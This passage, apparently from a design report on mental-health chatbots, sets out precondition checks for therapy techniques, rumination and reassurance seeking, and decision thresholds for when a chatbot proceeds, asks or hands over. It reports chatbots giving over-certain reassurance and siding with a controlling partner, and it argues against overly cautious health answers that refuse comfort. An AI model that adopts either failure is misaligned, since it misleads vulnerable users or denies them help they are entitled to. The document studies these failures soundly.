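This matters for a check because the model has to detect that it is about to use the technique. If experts can't agree on what a challenge is, an instruction to check the preconditions "before challenging the user" will apply at different times for different readers. A narrower trigger, such as "before asking for evidence against something the user believes", would be easier to follow. The AI classifier that Baldo and colleagues built to label turns is a small piece of evidence for this. Its instructions added a stricter rule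 that testing a belief must be the main point of the turn. It agreed with the psychologists on challenges better than they agreed with one another, at 0.467. The classifier also took a majority vote over five attempts, so the stricter rule may not fully explain the higher agreement.

The study measured agreement on labels. The psychologists didn't judge whether a contraindication applied, such as a client not trusting the therapist enough to be challenged. That judgment could easily be harder, since it depends on the client's state of mind as well as the therapist's words.

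Agreement on what makes a good reply can be even lower. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. The disagreement was also systematic, with the psychiatrists' average ratings differing by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

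In interviews, the three psychiatrists each described a different but coherent approach to rating. One put safety first, another mainly wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that doesn't represent anyone's clinical judgment. Three raters are too few to show how common each approach is, but their explanations suggest that more training on the rubric wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

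A check should separate facts from clinical preferences as far as possible. Clinicians with different philosophies could all find the answer to "Has someone who would know confirmed the dismissal?" in the transcript, but they may each answer "Is it appropriate to challenge this user?" according to their own preferences. Some preferences will remain, such as how readily to interrupt a conversation with questions about safety. The designer should choose a policy for these and write it down so that others can object to it.

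### Decision rules from just-in-time interventions

Designers of health apps have already had to write rules of this sort. A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* uses current information about a person, such as a stress reading from a sensor, to decide whether to offer support and what kind. Zhang, Dziak and colleagues (2025), in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, give a simple rule for an app that helps people stop smoking. Every two hours it applies this:

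IF stress is high, THEN suggest a way to manage it; ELSE send nothing.

The rule becomes more complicated when the stress reading is missing, perhaps because the person forgot to wear the sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe a ten-day trial of a smoking app that could send a prompt only if the person wasn't driving and hadn't switched on the phone's privacy mode. The app lacked some of this information at 42% of the 4,752 decision points. The researchers treated those cases as if the conditions held. Treating the conditions as unmet would have removed about half the occasions on which the app could send a prompt.

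The app also asked people whether they felt bad and whether they had cigarettes nearby, so that it could tailor some of its messages. In 37% of the cases where it was due to send a tailored message, they hadn't answered, so it sent a general one. Other apps use similar defaults. The diabetes app in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* sends a message from a general set when someone skips the questionnaire. The gambling app in *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* sends an encouraging message to people who reach none of its cutoffs for craving, confidence or expectations about gambling.

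If information is missing this often in trials with sensors and scheduled questions, it will be missing more often in an ordinary chat, so the instruction for unknown cases may affect more replies than the rest of the check. Unlike most of these apps, a chatbot can ask about the missing fact and use the answer in its next reply.

Dziak and Nahum-Shani (2025), in *Constructing Evidence-Based Tailoring Variables for Adaptive Interventions*, break the information behind such a rule into four choices: what to observe, when to measure it, when to decide, and what cutoff to use. Their example is an app for reducing cannabis use that offers human coaching to people who seldom open it. The designer might set the cutoff at less than one use a week, or at less than two. Data on who does badly without coaching isn't enough to choose between them, because the best cutoff also depends on how much coaching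 helps and what it costs. The app should offer coaching widely if it is cheap and effective, but only to people who clearly need it if it is burdensome and helps only a little.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's techniques. Naming five things in the room takes a minute and rarely does harm, so the chatbot can suggest it on fairly weak evidence that it suits the person. Guiding someone into a traumatic memory requires much stronger evidence.

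Timing decisions is easier for a chatbot than for an app. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* reviewed five such interventions and found that theory hadn't guided how often they made decisions, so they may have missed important moments. A chatbot can check the preconditions before every reply that would use a technique. It should also check again when something changes. If the client who expected to be fired writes three messages later that the boss has just emailed a termination letter, the earlier answer no longer holds.

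### Fixed rules and graded judgment

Four of the five apps in the review used decision trees, which sort people with a series of questions and fixed rules. A fixed rule gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same, and a clinician can read it and object to it. Fixed rules work well when the information is a number or a yes-or-no answer.

Conversation rarely provides information in the form a check needs. "He'll kill me if I bring it up" may mean that a husband will be annoyed or that he has threatened his wife's life. A rule that reacts to the word "kill" treats both cases the same way. A language model can make a graded judgment by weighing the sentence against everything else the wife has written, but it may judge the same conversation differently another time, and it is harder to find out why it judged as it did.

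The designer can specify the condition, the kinds of evidence that count and the response to each result, and leave the model to assess how strong the evidence is. The model should classify the condition as met, unmet or unknown rather than give a percentage, because a designer would have no reason to trust the difference between 60% and 70% without testing it against real cases.

A few conditions deserve fixed rules because a mistake could be disastrous and the right response is almost always clear. A user who is driving shouldn't close their eyes for a breathing exercise, however anxious they are. Someone under attack needs to get to safety before trying any technique. But the chatbot still needs judgment to tell whether a rule applies. Otherwise it will respond to a remembered attack as if it were happening now, as Gemini did with the hostage memory.

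*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026) notes that good decision rules are hard to design and that developers increasingly use AI to fit them to the individual. Learning the rules from data requires repeated measurements of how someone responds, which a general chatbot usually doesn't have.

### Checks for five techniques

The table applies the format to five techniques. One of them, assertive confrontation, means telling someone directly that their behaviour is a problem and what should change. The checks follow from the clinical evidence and the reported failures of chatbots, but nobody has tested them in this form.

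| Technique | Condition | Signs that it holds | Signs that it fails | If it fails | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the evidence | The thought might be wrong | It is a prediction or a guess about motives | It has happened, or someone who would know has confirmed it | Accept the fact; help with next steps or with conclusions that go beyond it | Ask what the user knows so far |
| Breathing or grounding | The distress is the obstacle, and the user is safe for now | The user is somewhere safe and asks for help calming down | Someone is threatening the user, or the user planned to stay with the feeling | In danger, help the user get to safety; in a planned exercise, support the plan | Ask where the user is and whether they want to calm down or stay with it |
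| Problem solving | The user can change something and wants to start | The user asks what to do, or a deadline is still open | Nothing is left to decide, or the user doesn't want advice yet | Listen, and come back to practical steps if they become useful | Ask whether the user wants ideas or wants to talk first |
| Assertive confrontation | The other person is unlikely to respond dangerously | Past disagreements ended without threats | Violence, threats, stalking, or control over money or movements | Don't rehearse it; talk about safety and specialist help | Ask what happened the last time they disagreed |
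| Exposure | The feared situation is safe and, for a traumatic memory, a clinician is guiding the work | The user describes an exercise agreed with a therapist | The danger is real, or the trauma is recent and no treatment has begun | Don't start it; listen without pressing for details | Ask whether this is part of a plan; don't push the user into the memory or out of it |

The check for confrontation is the hardest because it concerns someone who isn't in the conversation. A user who doesn't mention violence may not have experienced any, or she may be ashamed of it or think of it as ordinary arguing, so the chatbot should treat the risk as unknown. If she wants a flatmate to pay his share of the electricity bill, the chatbot can ask in one message what happened the last time they disagreed. It can help her plan what to say if he sulked for a day, but it shouldn't if he broke her phone.

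For the other techniques, the chatbot can often find the answer in what the user has already written. It shouldn't ask a woman whether she wants ideas if her message ends with "what should I do?"

### Keeping the list short

Every added check can block a technique that would have helped. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 5% of suitable users, and the mistakes are independent of one another. The share of suitable users who lose the technique is

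share blocked = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of checks. With three checks it is 14%, and with ten it is 40%.

A condition belongs on the list only if the chatbot's reply would depend on whether it holds. The chatbot must also be able to tell from the conversation, or by asking, whether the condition holds. It can't establish whether someone has a personality disorder, so a check that depends on this would nearly always come out as unknown. The list should also leave out warnings that later research has contradicted, such as the warning against using exposure with anyone who has psychosis.

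These tests eliminate much of the challenge card. They remove the three label boundaries, as well as shaming and the need for support first, which are matters of skill and timing. An urgent need for safety can be a single check for all techniques. Trust remains, and the chatbot can check it by noticing whether the user has said that the chatbot doesn't understand them. The designer then has to add two preconditions that the card leaves out: that the thought might be wrong, and that the person hasn't already weighed the evidence. This makes three checks specific to the technique, which the model needs only when it is considering that technique.

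Designers who disagree about which checks to keep could borrow a procedure from Mental Health First Aid, a training programme for members of the public. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests how chatbots refer people to professionals, describes how researchers wrote the programme's guidelines. In several rounds of surveys, mental health practitioners and people with experience of the condition in question accepted, rejected or revised each proposed item. The researchers kept an item only if at least 80% of each group supported it.

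A vote like this would remove rules that only one school of therapy believes in, and would give people who have received bad help a veto. But it measures opinion, and many therapists believed the old warning about exposure and psychosis, so that warning might well have passed. A panel could also unanimously accept "don't challenge someone who doesn't trust you" and still disagree about whether a particular user trusts the AI. Before adopting a check, a designer should have several clinicians apply it to the same conversations, and rewrite it if they can't agree.

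## Telling whether the person has already examined the evidence

At 1:40 a.m., a payroll analyst writes to a chatbot. Her company is cutting her team from twelve people to eight, and she thinks she will be laid off. She has listed the reasons she might be laid off (she joined last, and her main project ends in June) and the reasons she might be kept (she had a good review in March, and nobody else understands the pension software). On Tuesday she asked her manager, who said that nobody had decided yet and that he would tell everyone on the 14th. "I've already thought this through," she writes, "and I still can't sleep."

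Her fear is a prediction that nobody has confirmed, so it might be wrong. A chatbot that checked only this precondition would ask what makes her think she will lose her job. But examining the evidence also assumes that she hasn't already done so, and she has just set out both sides and asked the person most likely to know.

That rules out one technique but doesn't settle what to do instead. People say "I've already thought this through" in at least four situations, and they need different help in each.

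### Four situations behind the same sentence

| Situation | Wording that suggests it | Question to ask | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person weighed the evidence and the thought is true | "It's confirmed", "I got the letter" | "Has anyone who would know told you it's happening?" | Stop testing the thought and help with what follows from it |
| The person weighed the evidence and the thought is false, but it still feels true | "I know I'm safe, but it doesn't feel that way" | "Leaving the feeling aside, how likely do you think it is?" | Offer no more proof; help them carry on while the feeling lasts |
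| The person looked at one side only | "All the signs are there", "everything points to it" | "What did you find that points the other way?" | Examine the missing side, once |
| The person keeps weighing the same evidence | "I keep going over it", "but what if…" | "What did you learn the last time you went through it?" | Stop weighing; turn to one concrete step, or to rest |

If the analyst's manager had told her that her post was being cut, she would answer yes to the first question, and the chatbot could turn to the options for true thoughts, such as practical steps. If he had instead confirmed in writing that her post was safe, she might put the risk of losing it at one in fifty and still lie awake. She already accepts the evidence, so there is no mistaken belief for more of it to correct. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and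 King, 2026) describes an alternative for people who feel driven to ask again. The person notices that they are having the thought that they need to ask once more, and does something they care about while the urge is still there. The analyst could book the summer holiday she has been putting off. But if she put the risk at 80% despite the written confirmation, she would not have accepted the evidence, and the chatbot should find out what she thinks is wrong with it.

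Someone who has looked at both sides can usually name a point from the other side straight away. If a person answers "nothing, really", they may never have looked. Examining the evidence is still the right technique for that person, so a chatbot shouldn't drop it just because they write "I've already thought this through." In Ynetnews' *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, clinical psychologist Liora Goichman-Magril suggests that users ask a chatbot to separate what definitely happened from what they are interpreting or fearing, and to say what information is missing. A chatbot can do this without being asked. However, failing to name a point doesn't prove that someone was careless, because sometimes there is no evidence on the other side.

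Repeated weighing is the hardest to recognise because each round can look sensible. Zaboski and colleagues suggest finding out how the person knew when to stop. People stop a task when it is done, but they stop seeking reassurance when they reach a certain feeling. The analyst finished a task if she stopped writing her lists because she had nothing to add. If she kept rewriting them until she felt calm, she will probably start again when the calm wears off. Nobody has tested how reliably this distinguishes the two in practice.

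The situations can also overlap. Someone may go over the same one-sided list of evidence every night without having considered the other side, which is worth looking at once before they stop reviewing the list.

The analyst doesn't fit any of the first three rows. She looked at both sides fairly, and no one will know whether her fear is true until the 14th. The chatbot doesn't know whether she is still weighing the evidence in bed, so it should ask.

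### Rumination

Edward Watkins, a clinical psychologist at the University of Exeter, has spent much of his career studying why people get stuck in such thinking. In *Reflecting on rumination*, Watkins and Roberts (2020) define rumination as repeated thinking about a low mood, including its causes and meaning, and distinguish it from worry, which is about bad things that may happen. By these definitions, the analyst is worrying. But Watkins and Roberts also note that rumination and worry occur together and have similar effects.

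In the reviewed experiments, some people think about their feelings and what caused them, while others imagine unrelated scenes. Thinking about their feelings makes the mood stronger and longer-lasting in people who are already sad, anxious or angry, but makes no difference to people in an ordinary mood. This is one reason to be more careful about starting an exercise at two in the morning than at lunchtime.

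Rumination also makes people worse at solving problems. They become more pessimistic and find it harder to think of specific steps. Yet ruminators report that they understand their problems better, which helps explain why they keep ruminating. The analyst may feel she is making progress when she goes over her lists a fourth time.

In the Society for a Science of Clinical Psychology's *Transcript of interview with Dr. Edward Watkins*, Watkins explains that people naturally dwell on a goal they haven't reached until they resolve it in some way. Dwelling becomes a habit when it happens so often in the same circumstances, such as feeling low or lying in bed, that the circumstances alone can set it off. The analyst can't resolve her goal before the 14th, so a few bad nights over it are ordinary, and a chatbot has no reason to suggest she has a disorder.

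Watkins developed a version of CBT for people who habitually ruminate. In Psychwire's *Rumination-Focused CBT*, he says it focuses less on whether a thought is accurate and more on whether the thinking is helping the person. Clients practise moving from questions such as "Why me?" to asking how something happened and what they can do about it.

The wording often shows the difference. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "what if I never get over this?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as one of concrete thinking. It also describes research in which people with generalized anxiety disorder expressed their worries more abstractly than other people did, and more concretely after CBT. The analyst can use a bank statement on Saturday to answer "How long would my savings last?", but she has no way to answer "What if I never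 find another job?"

In *Rumination-focused cognitive–behavioural therapy for residual depression*, Watkins, Mullan and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people whose depression had persisted despite medication to their usual treatment, alone or with up to 12 sessions of rumination-focused therapy. *Rumination-focused cognitive behaviour therapy vs. cognitive behaviour therapy for depression* (Hvenegaard, Watkins and colleagues, 2015) reports that 62% of the people given the extra sessions recovered, compared with 21% of the others. Those given the extra sessions also had more time with a therapist, which may account for part of the difference.

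Watkins and Moberly (2009) tested concrete thinking more directly in a smaller study, *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria*. They gave people with persistent low mood daily relaxation recordings for a week, and also gave some of them practice in thinking specifically about upsetting events. Depressive symptoms fell further in the group with the extra practice.

These studies support offering a ruminating user something other than another review of the evidence. They don't show that another review does harm, because none of them compared one review with several. Standard CBT, which includes examining evidence, also helps many people who ruminate. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy* cites meta-analyses in which therapy aimed at repetitive thinking did about as well as general CBT, or better. Watkins also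 earns royalties from the treatment manual. The practical argument for a chatbot is simpler, because the analyst has already reviewed her evidence and nothing has changed since Tuesday.

### Reassurance seeking

Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) gives the clearest account of how repeated answers can make things worse. People with OCD have unwanted, frightening thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the fear (compulsions). Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. A man who fears that he has hit a cyclist without noticing may ask his wife whether she heard a bump. She says no and he relaxes, but ten minutes later he wonders whether she was really listening.

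His relief reinforces the asking and keeps him from finding out that the doubt would have faded without an answer, much as the woman on the train might credit her breathing exercise for the end of a panic attack. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026) adds that he doesn't learn that he already had enough information. He is asking because he can't bear even slight doubt, which his wife can't fully remove.

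Zaboski and colleagues report that people with OCD often hide what they are doing and ask more insistently when an answer doesn't sound certain enough. When relatives keep answering, symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well.

Examining the evidence can have the same effect as the wife's answer. Suppose the analyst goes through her lists with the chatbot, and they conclude that her knowledge of the pension software will probably save her. She feels better until she remembers that the company could buy different software. The chatbot answers that worry, and she thinks of another. Even if every round is well reasoned, the relief won't last, because her manager hasn't decided yet and she can't work out the decision by reasoning.

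Most requests for reassurance aren't like this. Barkhuff (2026) reports in *Reassurance Robots* that 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, so most people who ask "Will I be all right?" don't have it. The analyst's question to her manager on Tuesday was a sensible way to get information. It would become reassurance seeking, in the clinical sense, only if she kept asking after he had told her all he knew.

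### Chatbots as a source of repeated reassurance

A wife eventually gets tired of the question or notices how often she hears it, but a chatbot can answer at any hour without tiring, and the user can reword the question until the answer feels right. Barkhuff read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD and found 31 that described compulsions involving AI. Some people had turned to ChatGPT to avoid bothering family or friends. One poster suspected that their friends saw them as recovered, when they had only started asking the chatbot instead.

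Shame may also lead people to seek reassurance online. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) describes a study in which people were more likely to do so when they felt ashamed or feared being judged. People may therefore ask a chatbot questions they ask nobody else. The posts Barkhuff studied can't show how common this is, because she selected them by keyword from one forum and coded them alone.

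Wang took 360 Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance about their health, decisions or relationships, and sent each one to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.6 and Gemma-4. GPT-5.4 then judged the replies and found too much certainty in 68% of Claude's, 82% of its own, 96% of Gemma's and 98% of Qwen's. Claude pointed out the user's pattern of seeking reassurance in 38% of its replies, and the other three did so in about 20%.

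These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The judge marked down one reply that told a user terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that thinking about the disease can't cause it. That is true, and the user may not have known it. GPT-5.4 was also judging its own replies. Each model was given only one message, so Wang couldn't see what would happen the next time the user asked.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with various psychiatric problems. The chatbots behaved best when users had OCD and when users mainly wanted reassurance. Yet in the simulations in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), absolute reassurance and promises of zero risk were the most common failures. Both results can be right if chatbots reassure people often but each reply does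 little harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped their conversations after ten exchanges at most, which is too short to show the effect of asking for reassurance every night for a month.

No study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with recovery, as Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge. They infer that it does from the effects of reassurance by relatives. The inference is reasonable but not strong enough to justify a chatbot refusing to comfort people.

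Refusing could also do harm. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that excessively cautious health answers are dangerous for people with anxiety or OCD, many of whom don't know they have it. If someone asks about a headache, a list of rare tumours that the chatbot "can't rule out" gives them several new things to check. The first time a user asks, the chatbot should give a plain answer that is as certain as the facts allow. If the user asks again with no new facts, it can say that the answer hasn't changed and ask what brought the doubt back.

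### What a transcript can and cannot show

To follow that advice, a chatbot has to know that the person is asking the same question again. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) shows how easily it can miss this. The paper covers three years of conversations between Pan, who has panic disorder, and ChatGPT. In one, he gave a blood-pressure reading and asked whether it was safe. ChatGPT told him that one reading didn't mean an emergency. When he measured again and reported the result, ChatGPT began to ask why he was rechecking. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79, it asked him to stop. He mentioned only afterwards that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour.

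His first message looked like an ordinary question, and ChatGPT couldn't have known about the other readings. The word "finally" was the best clue, because it showed he had been waiting for a number that would let him feel safe. The excerpt ends with ChatGPT's advice and doesn't show whether he took it.

"I made two lists" is a better sign that a user has examined the evidence than "I've thought about it loads". The lists themselves are better still, because the chatbot can see whether they cover both sides.

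Earlier turns show which facts the user has already given. They can also show that the chatbot is causing the repetition. The first version of the restructuring chatbot in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* sometimes asked similar questions repeatedly, so its developers added checks against repetition and limited the number of turns in each stage. Before a chatbot concludes that a user is stuck repeating the same points, it should check that it hasn't kept asking for the same evidence.

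**Repeated questions across sessions** are the best evidence of a loop, but the chatbot needs a record of those sessions and has to recognise the same fear in different words. It must also notice new evidence. If the analyst returns on Friday because her manager has asked her to teach a colleague the pension software, she has good reason to reconsider the question.

Certain phrases can prompt a closer look. Wang searched Reddit for wording such as "I've been told but" and "my doctor said but", which suggests that the person wasn't satisfied with an earlier answer. GPT-5.4 classified only 959 of the roughly 1,900 posts she collected as reassurance seeking, so a chatbot that reacted to phrases alone would be wrong about half the time. Three people who read and sorted 100 whole posts did much better, reaching an agreement of 0.80 out of 1.

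**Silence** tells a chatbot very little. Suppose 100 people write that they are afraid of losing their job, and 60 of them have already weighed the evidence. Few people explain this in a first message, so say that only 15 of the 60 mention it. That leaves 85 people who say nothing about it, of whom 45 have weighed the evidence and 40 haven't:

share of silent users who have weighed it = 45 ÷ 85 = 53%

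Before reading the message, the chatbot would have put the chance that the person had already examined the evidence at 60%. The message doesn't mention doing so, which lowers the chance to 53%, still too high to assume that the person hasn't. Asking "What have you already looked into?" would settle the question in one message.

The same applies to repetition. Pan didn't mention his other readings at first, and someone who is ashamed of asking may never mention how often they ask. If a user seems to be going over the same question repeatedly, the chatbot should offer this as a guess they can reject, such as "It sounds as if you've been over this a few times. Is that right?" *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* uses a similar safeguard. When the program infers that a user's thinking has changed, it shows them which of their own words led to that inference, and they can disagree.

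### Users who overstate how carefully they have looked

People can sincerely believe they have thought something through and be wrong. Rumination gives people a feeling of insight, so someone who says "I've spent weeks on this" may have spent those weeks ruminating without examining the evidence. Recognizing the pattern doesn't always stop it. In Prospect, a writer with OCD recalls knowing that seeking reassurance online was a compulsion but repeatedly going back to ChatGPT anyway.

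Telling someone that they haven't really looked at the evidence would probably start an argument. The chatbot can find out more by asking, "What ended up on each side?" This way it takes the person's claim seriously, and the answer will show whether they considered anything that didn't fit their conclusion.

Checking whether the person has already examined the evidence works less well with a fixed false belief. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him may have investigated for months. He may have photographs of their bins, a log of their footsteps and a laboratory report on his tap water. If the laboratory found no poison, he concludes that they stopped before he took the sample. He has done more research than most users, but no result could change his mind.

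It is useful to ask him, "What would you expect to find if they weren't doing it?" The analyst could easily answer the equivalent question by saying that her manager would tell her on the 14th that she was staying. The man may be unable to imagine an answer, or may say that finding no evidence of it would only show how careful they are. Clinicians look for something similar when they rate how convinced a person is of a belief and how fixed it is.

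If he can't answer, the chatbot shouldn't go through his evidence with him. He would find an explanation for every objection and add every point it accepted to his theory. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour deteriorated faster during those conversations than with other users. Changing course partway through helped, so a chatbot that has spent six messages discussing footsteps should still stop and return to his fear.

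A chatbot can't diagnose him from his answer, though, because frightened people give odd answers, some neighbours really are dangerous, and it can't test his water for poison. If he has stomach pains and thinks he has swallowed poison, he needs urgent medical advice whether or not he is right about where it came from.

### Two replies to the analyst

A poor reply to the analyst might read:

> That sounds really stressful. Let's look at the evidence together. What makes you think you'll lose your job, and what suggests you might keep it? You had a great review and you're the only one who knows the pension software, so I'm sure you'll be fine.

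The opening is kind, but it would suit almost any message. The question asks for two lists that she has just typed out, so she will reasonably conclude that the chatbot didn't read them. The last sentence expresses a certainty that even her manager doesn't have. She will probably reply that she joined last, which will start them weighing the evidence again at two in the morning.

A better reply might be:

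> You've looked at both sides and asked your manager, and he doesn't know yet either. Going through it again tonight won't tell you who's leaving. The 14th must feel a long way off. When you lie down, are you going over the same points, or trying to work out something new?

The first sentence shows that the chatbot has read her message and treats her checking as finished. The second explains why the chatbot isn't offering to examine the evidence, without telling her she is thinking badly, which she isn't. The third acknowledges that waiting is hard without predicting how the wait will end. The question addresses what her message leaves open and doesn't assume she is ruminating, since she has said only that she can't sleep.

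If a user lying awake says she is going over the same points for the third night running, the chatbot can suggest that she get up. Watkins recommends that people who ruminate in bed go somewhere else and do something until they feel sleepy, then go back to bed, and repeat this if necessary. This is meant to break the link between being in bed and ruminating. He also has clients plan ahead, for example, "If I start on the lists again, I'll get up and fold the laundry." This may not work the first night. Watkins cites research on other habits, which took 60 to 100 repetitions to become fully automatic.

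If she says she is trying to work out how she would pay the rent, she has a new practical problem. She could write it down now and go through her savings and notice period with the chatbot in the morning.

She may instead ask, "But do *you* think I'll keep my job?" The chatbot can answer that it doesn't know, and nobody will until the 14th. If she asks twice more, it can gently mention that she has asked before and the answer doesn't seem to help for long.

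Some users will indicate that they have already examined the evidence. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test case about a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and has booked a doctor's appointment. She says that reassurance helps for "maybe twelve minutes" and asks for company instead of solutions. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 for holding back advice, and GPT-5 scored 4.5. But GPT-4.1 also told her that sometimes the best anyone can do is keep repeating kind, true things. That isn't advice about her lump, but it may well be more reassurance that wears off just as quickly. A chatbot could instead keep her company by asking about the book she is teaching that week.

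## Deciding whether to proceed, ask, change technique or hand over

A woman asks a chatbot to help her feel less "paranoid" about her partner. She says he checks her phone most evenings and threatened her last month. Several techniques could make her less afraid, but that would help her only if her fear is greater than the danger.

The chatbot has four choices. It can proceed, which gives her what she asked for and, if her fear is exaggerated, some relief tonight. It can ask a question first, which delays the help but may reveal a fact that changes the reply. It can change technique, for example by helping her plan what to do if he threatens her again instead of trying to reduce her fear. Or it can hand over, by helping her reach someone who can do what a chatbot can't, such as an adviser at a domestic violence service.

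If someone's life is in immediate danger, the chatbot should hand over. Otherwise the choice depends mostly on how likely the precondition is to hold and how much harm the technique would do if it didn't.

### When to proceed

Let p be the probability that the precondition holds, b the benefit of the technique if it does, and h the harm if it doesn't. Give a neutral reply, such as a few kind words that change nothing, a value of 0. Then

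value of proceeding = p × b − (1 − p) × h

This is above 0 when

p > h ÷ (h + b)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the precondition only has to be more likely than not to be met. If the harm would be four times the benefit, the probability has to be above 80%, and at twenty times it has to be above 95%.

For the woman, suppose that b is 1, and that h is 4 because calming a justified fear could keep her with a man who may hurt her. Suppose also that the chatbot thinks there is a 0.85 probability that her fear is exaggerated. All three numbers are invented, and 0.85 is much too high given that the man has made threats. Proceeding is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, which is better than a neutral reply.

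The technique also has to be worth more than the other techniques. If helping her plan for her safety is worth 0.3, the chatbot should do that instead, even though the probability is above the threshold.

### When to ask

Now suppose the chatbot can ask a question that detects 80% of failed preconditions but also raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where the precondition holds. Imagine 1,000 women in the same position. On the optimistic estimate, 850 have an exaggerated fear and 150 are in danger. The question flags 120 of the women in danger and, wrongly, 85 of the others. The chatbot gives all of these women a neutral reply and proceeds with the remaining 795, of whom 30 are in danger:

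value with the question = (765 × 1 − 30 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 0.645

That is 0.395 more than proceeding without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if its burden on her is less than 0.395, on a scale where a successful technique is worth 1. The burden includes the delay and any feeling that the chatbot is interrogating her.

In a contrasting case, a man has a driving test tomorrow, thinks he will fail, and wants to go through the evidence. If he has already done so, he loses a few minutes by repeating it, so h is set at 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same. Proceeding then has a value of 0.775. Even a question that never gave a wrong result would raise this only to 0.85, so asking would be better only if its drawbacks reduced that value by less than 0.075.

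The imperfect question isn't worth asking him, even if asking has no downside, because no answer would change the chatbot's decision. Of the 205 men in 1,000 whom the question would flag, 85 (41%) could still benefit from the technique. That is above the 33% threshold for such a small harm, so the chatbot should proceed even if his answer flags him.

With a more realistic estimate, the same reasoning gives a different result for the woman. If the probability that her fear is exaggerated is 40%, proceeding without asking is worth −2. A reassuring answer raises the probability to 75%, which is still below the 80% needed to proceed in her case. So the chatbot shouldn't try to talk her out of her fear, even if she says everything is fine. It should still ask questions to find out how to help her stay safe.

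### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the true values of b and h, but a designer can use a range. If clinicians think the harm would be two to ten times the benefit, the threshold is between 67% and 91%. A chatbot that estimates the probability at 85% can't tell whether to proceed, which is a good reason to ask.

The probability is also unreliable because it depends on how well the model reads the person. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 items in English and Chinese. In English, the best scores were 60% for recognising emotions that people stated or showed openly and 38% for hidden emotions.

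In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", while the answer key gave aversion or dissatisfaction. The key is open to argument, and newer models may do better, but Lv and colleagues repeatedly found models mistaking restrained resistance for hurt. A chatbot that made this mistake could comfort a user who was objecting to its suggestion.

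Some harm appears long after the conversation. If the chatbot persuades the woman that she is overreacting, she may feel better and thank it, but her partner may hurt her months later. A company that estimated h from users' ratings would record this conversation as a success.

Fear and shame also affect her answers. If he reads her messages, or if she is ashamed of having stayed, she may write that he would never really hurt her. If this reduces the share of dangerous cases that the question detects from 80% to 40%, the gain from asking falls from 0.395 to 0.155 under the optimistic estimate, and the chatbot wrongly calms 90 of the 150 women in danger instead of 30. When someone has a reason to hide the danger, the chatbot should give much more weight to an answer that reveals it than to one that denies it.

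The formula also treats her fear as the only thing that might be mistaken. Her partner may have been the first to call her paranoid, and a chatbot that tries to correct her fear would be taking his side. Similarly, in the sessions that Iftikhar and colleagues observed, a chatbot told one peer counsellor that their own actions were contributing to their mental health problems. Another counsellor said that such replies could lead users to "question their own reality".

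### How to ask

The chatbot could reply to the woman like this:

> Anyone might be on edge if their partner had gone through their phone and threatened them, so I don't want to assume your fear is the problem. Could he see this conversation? I'm asking because that affects what's safe to write here. You don't have to answer.

The reply begins by acknowledging her situation, using details from her message. A model can identify a feeling correctly and still respond to it badly. In one Chinese scenario from the test by Lv and colleagues, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao pointed out that he had remembered that birthday but forgotten their anniversary. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.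 GPT-5 had the second-highest score of the nine models for recognising emotions and judging social situations in Chinese, yet it came last when the researchers compared the models' replies.

The chatbot asks one question, "Could he see this conversation?", and explains why it is asking. Without the reason, the question might sound like an accusation that she is hiding something. If she says that he can't see it, the chatbot can then ask what he said when he threatened her. That is better than asking whether he is abusive, because she can report his words without deciding what to call them. If she doesn't answer, the chatbot should assume that he might read the conversation.

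Permission to decline helps, but not everyone will use it. A peer counsellor who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues said that the model still made quite a few mistakes, but that they knew enough to redirect it. A user who has never had therapy may not know that a question is unusual or that a technique isn't working. The chatbot therefore has to look for signs of reluctance, such as a short or evasive answer, rather than wait for the user to object.

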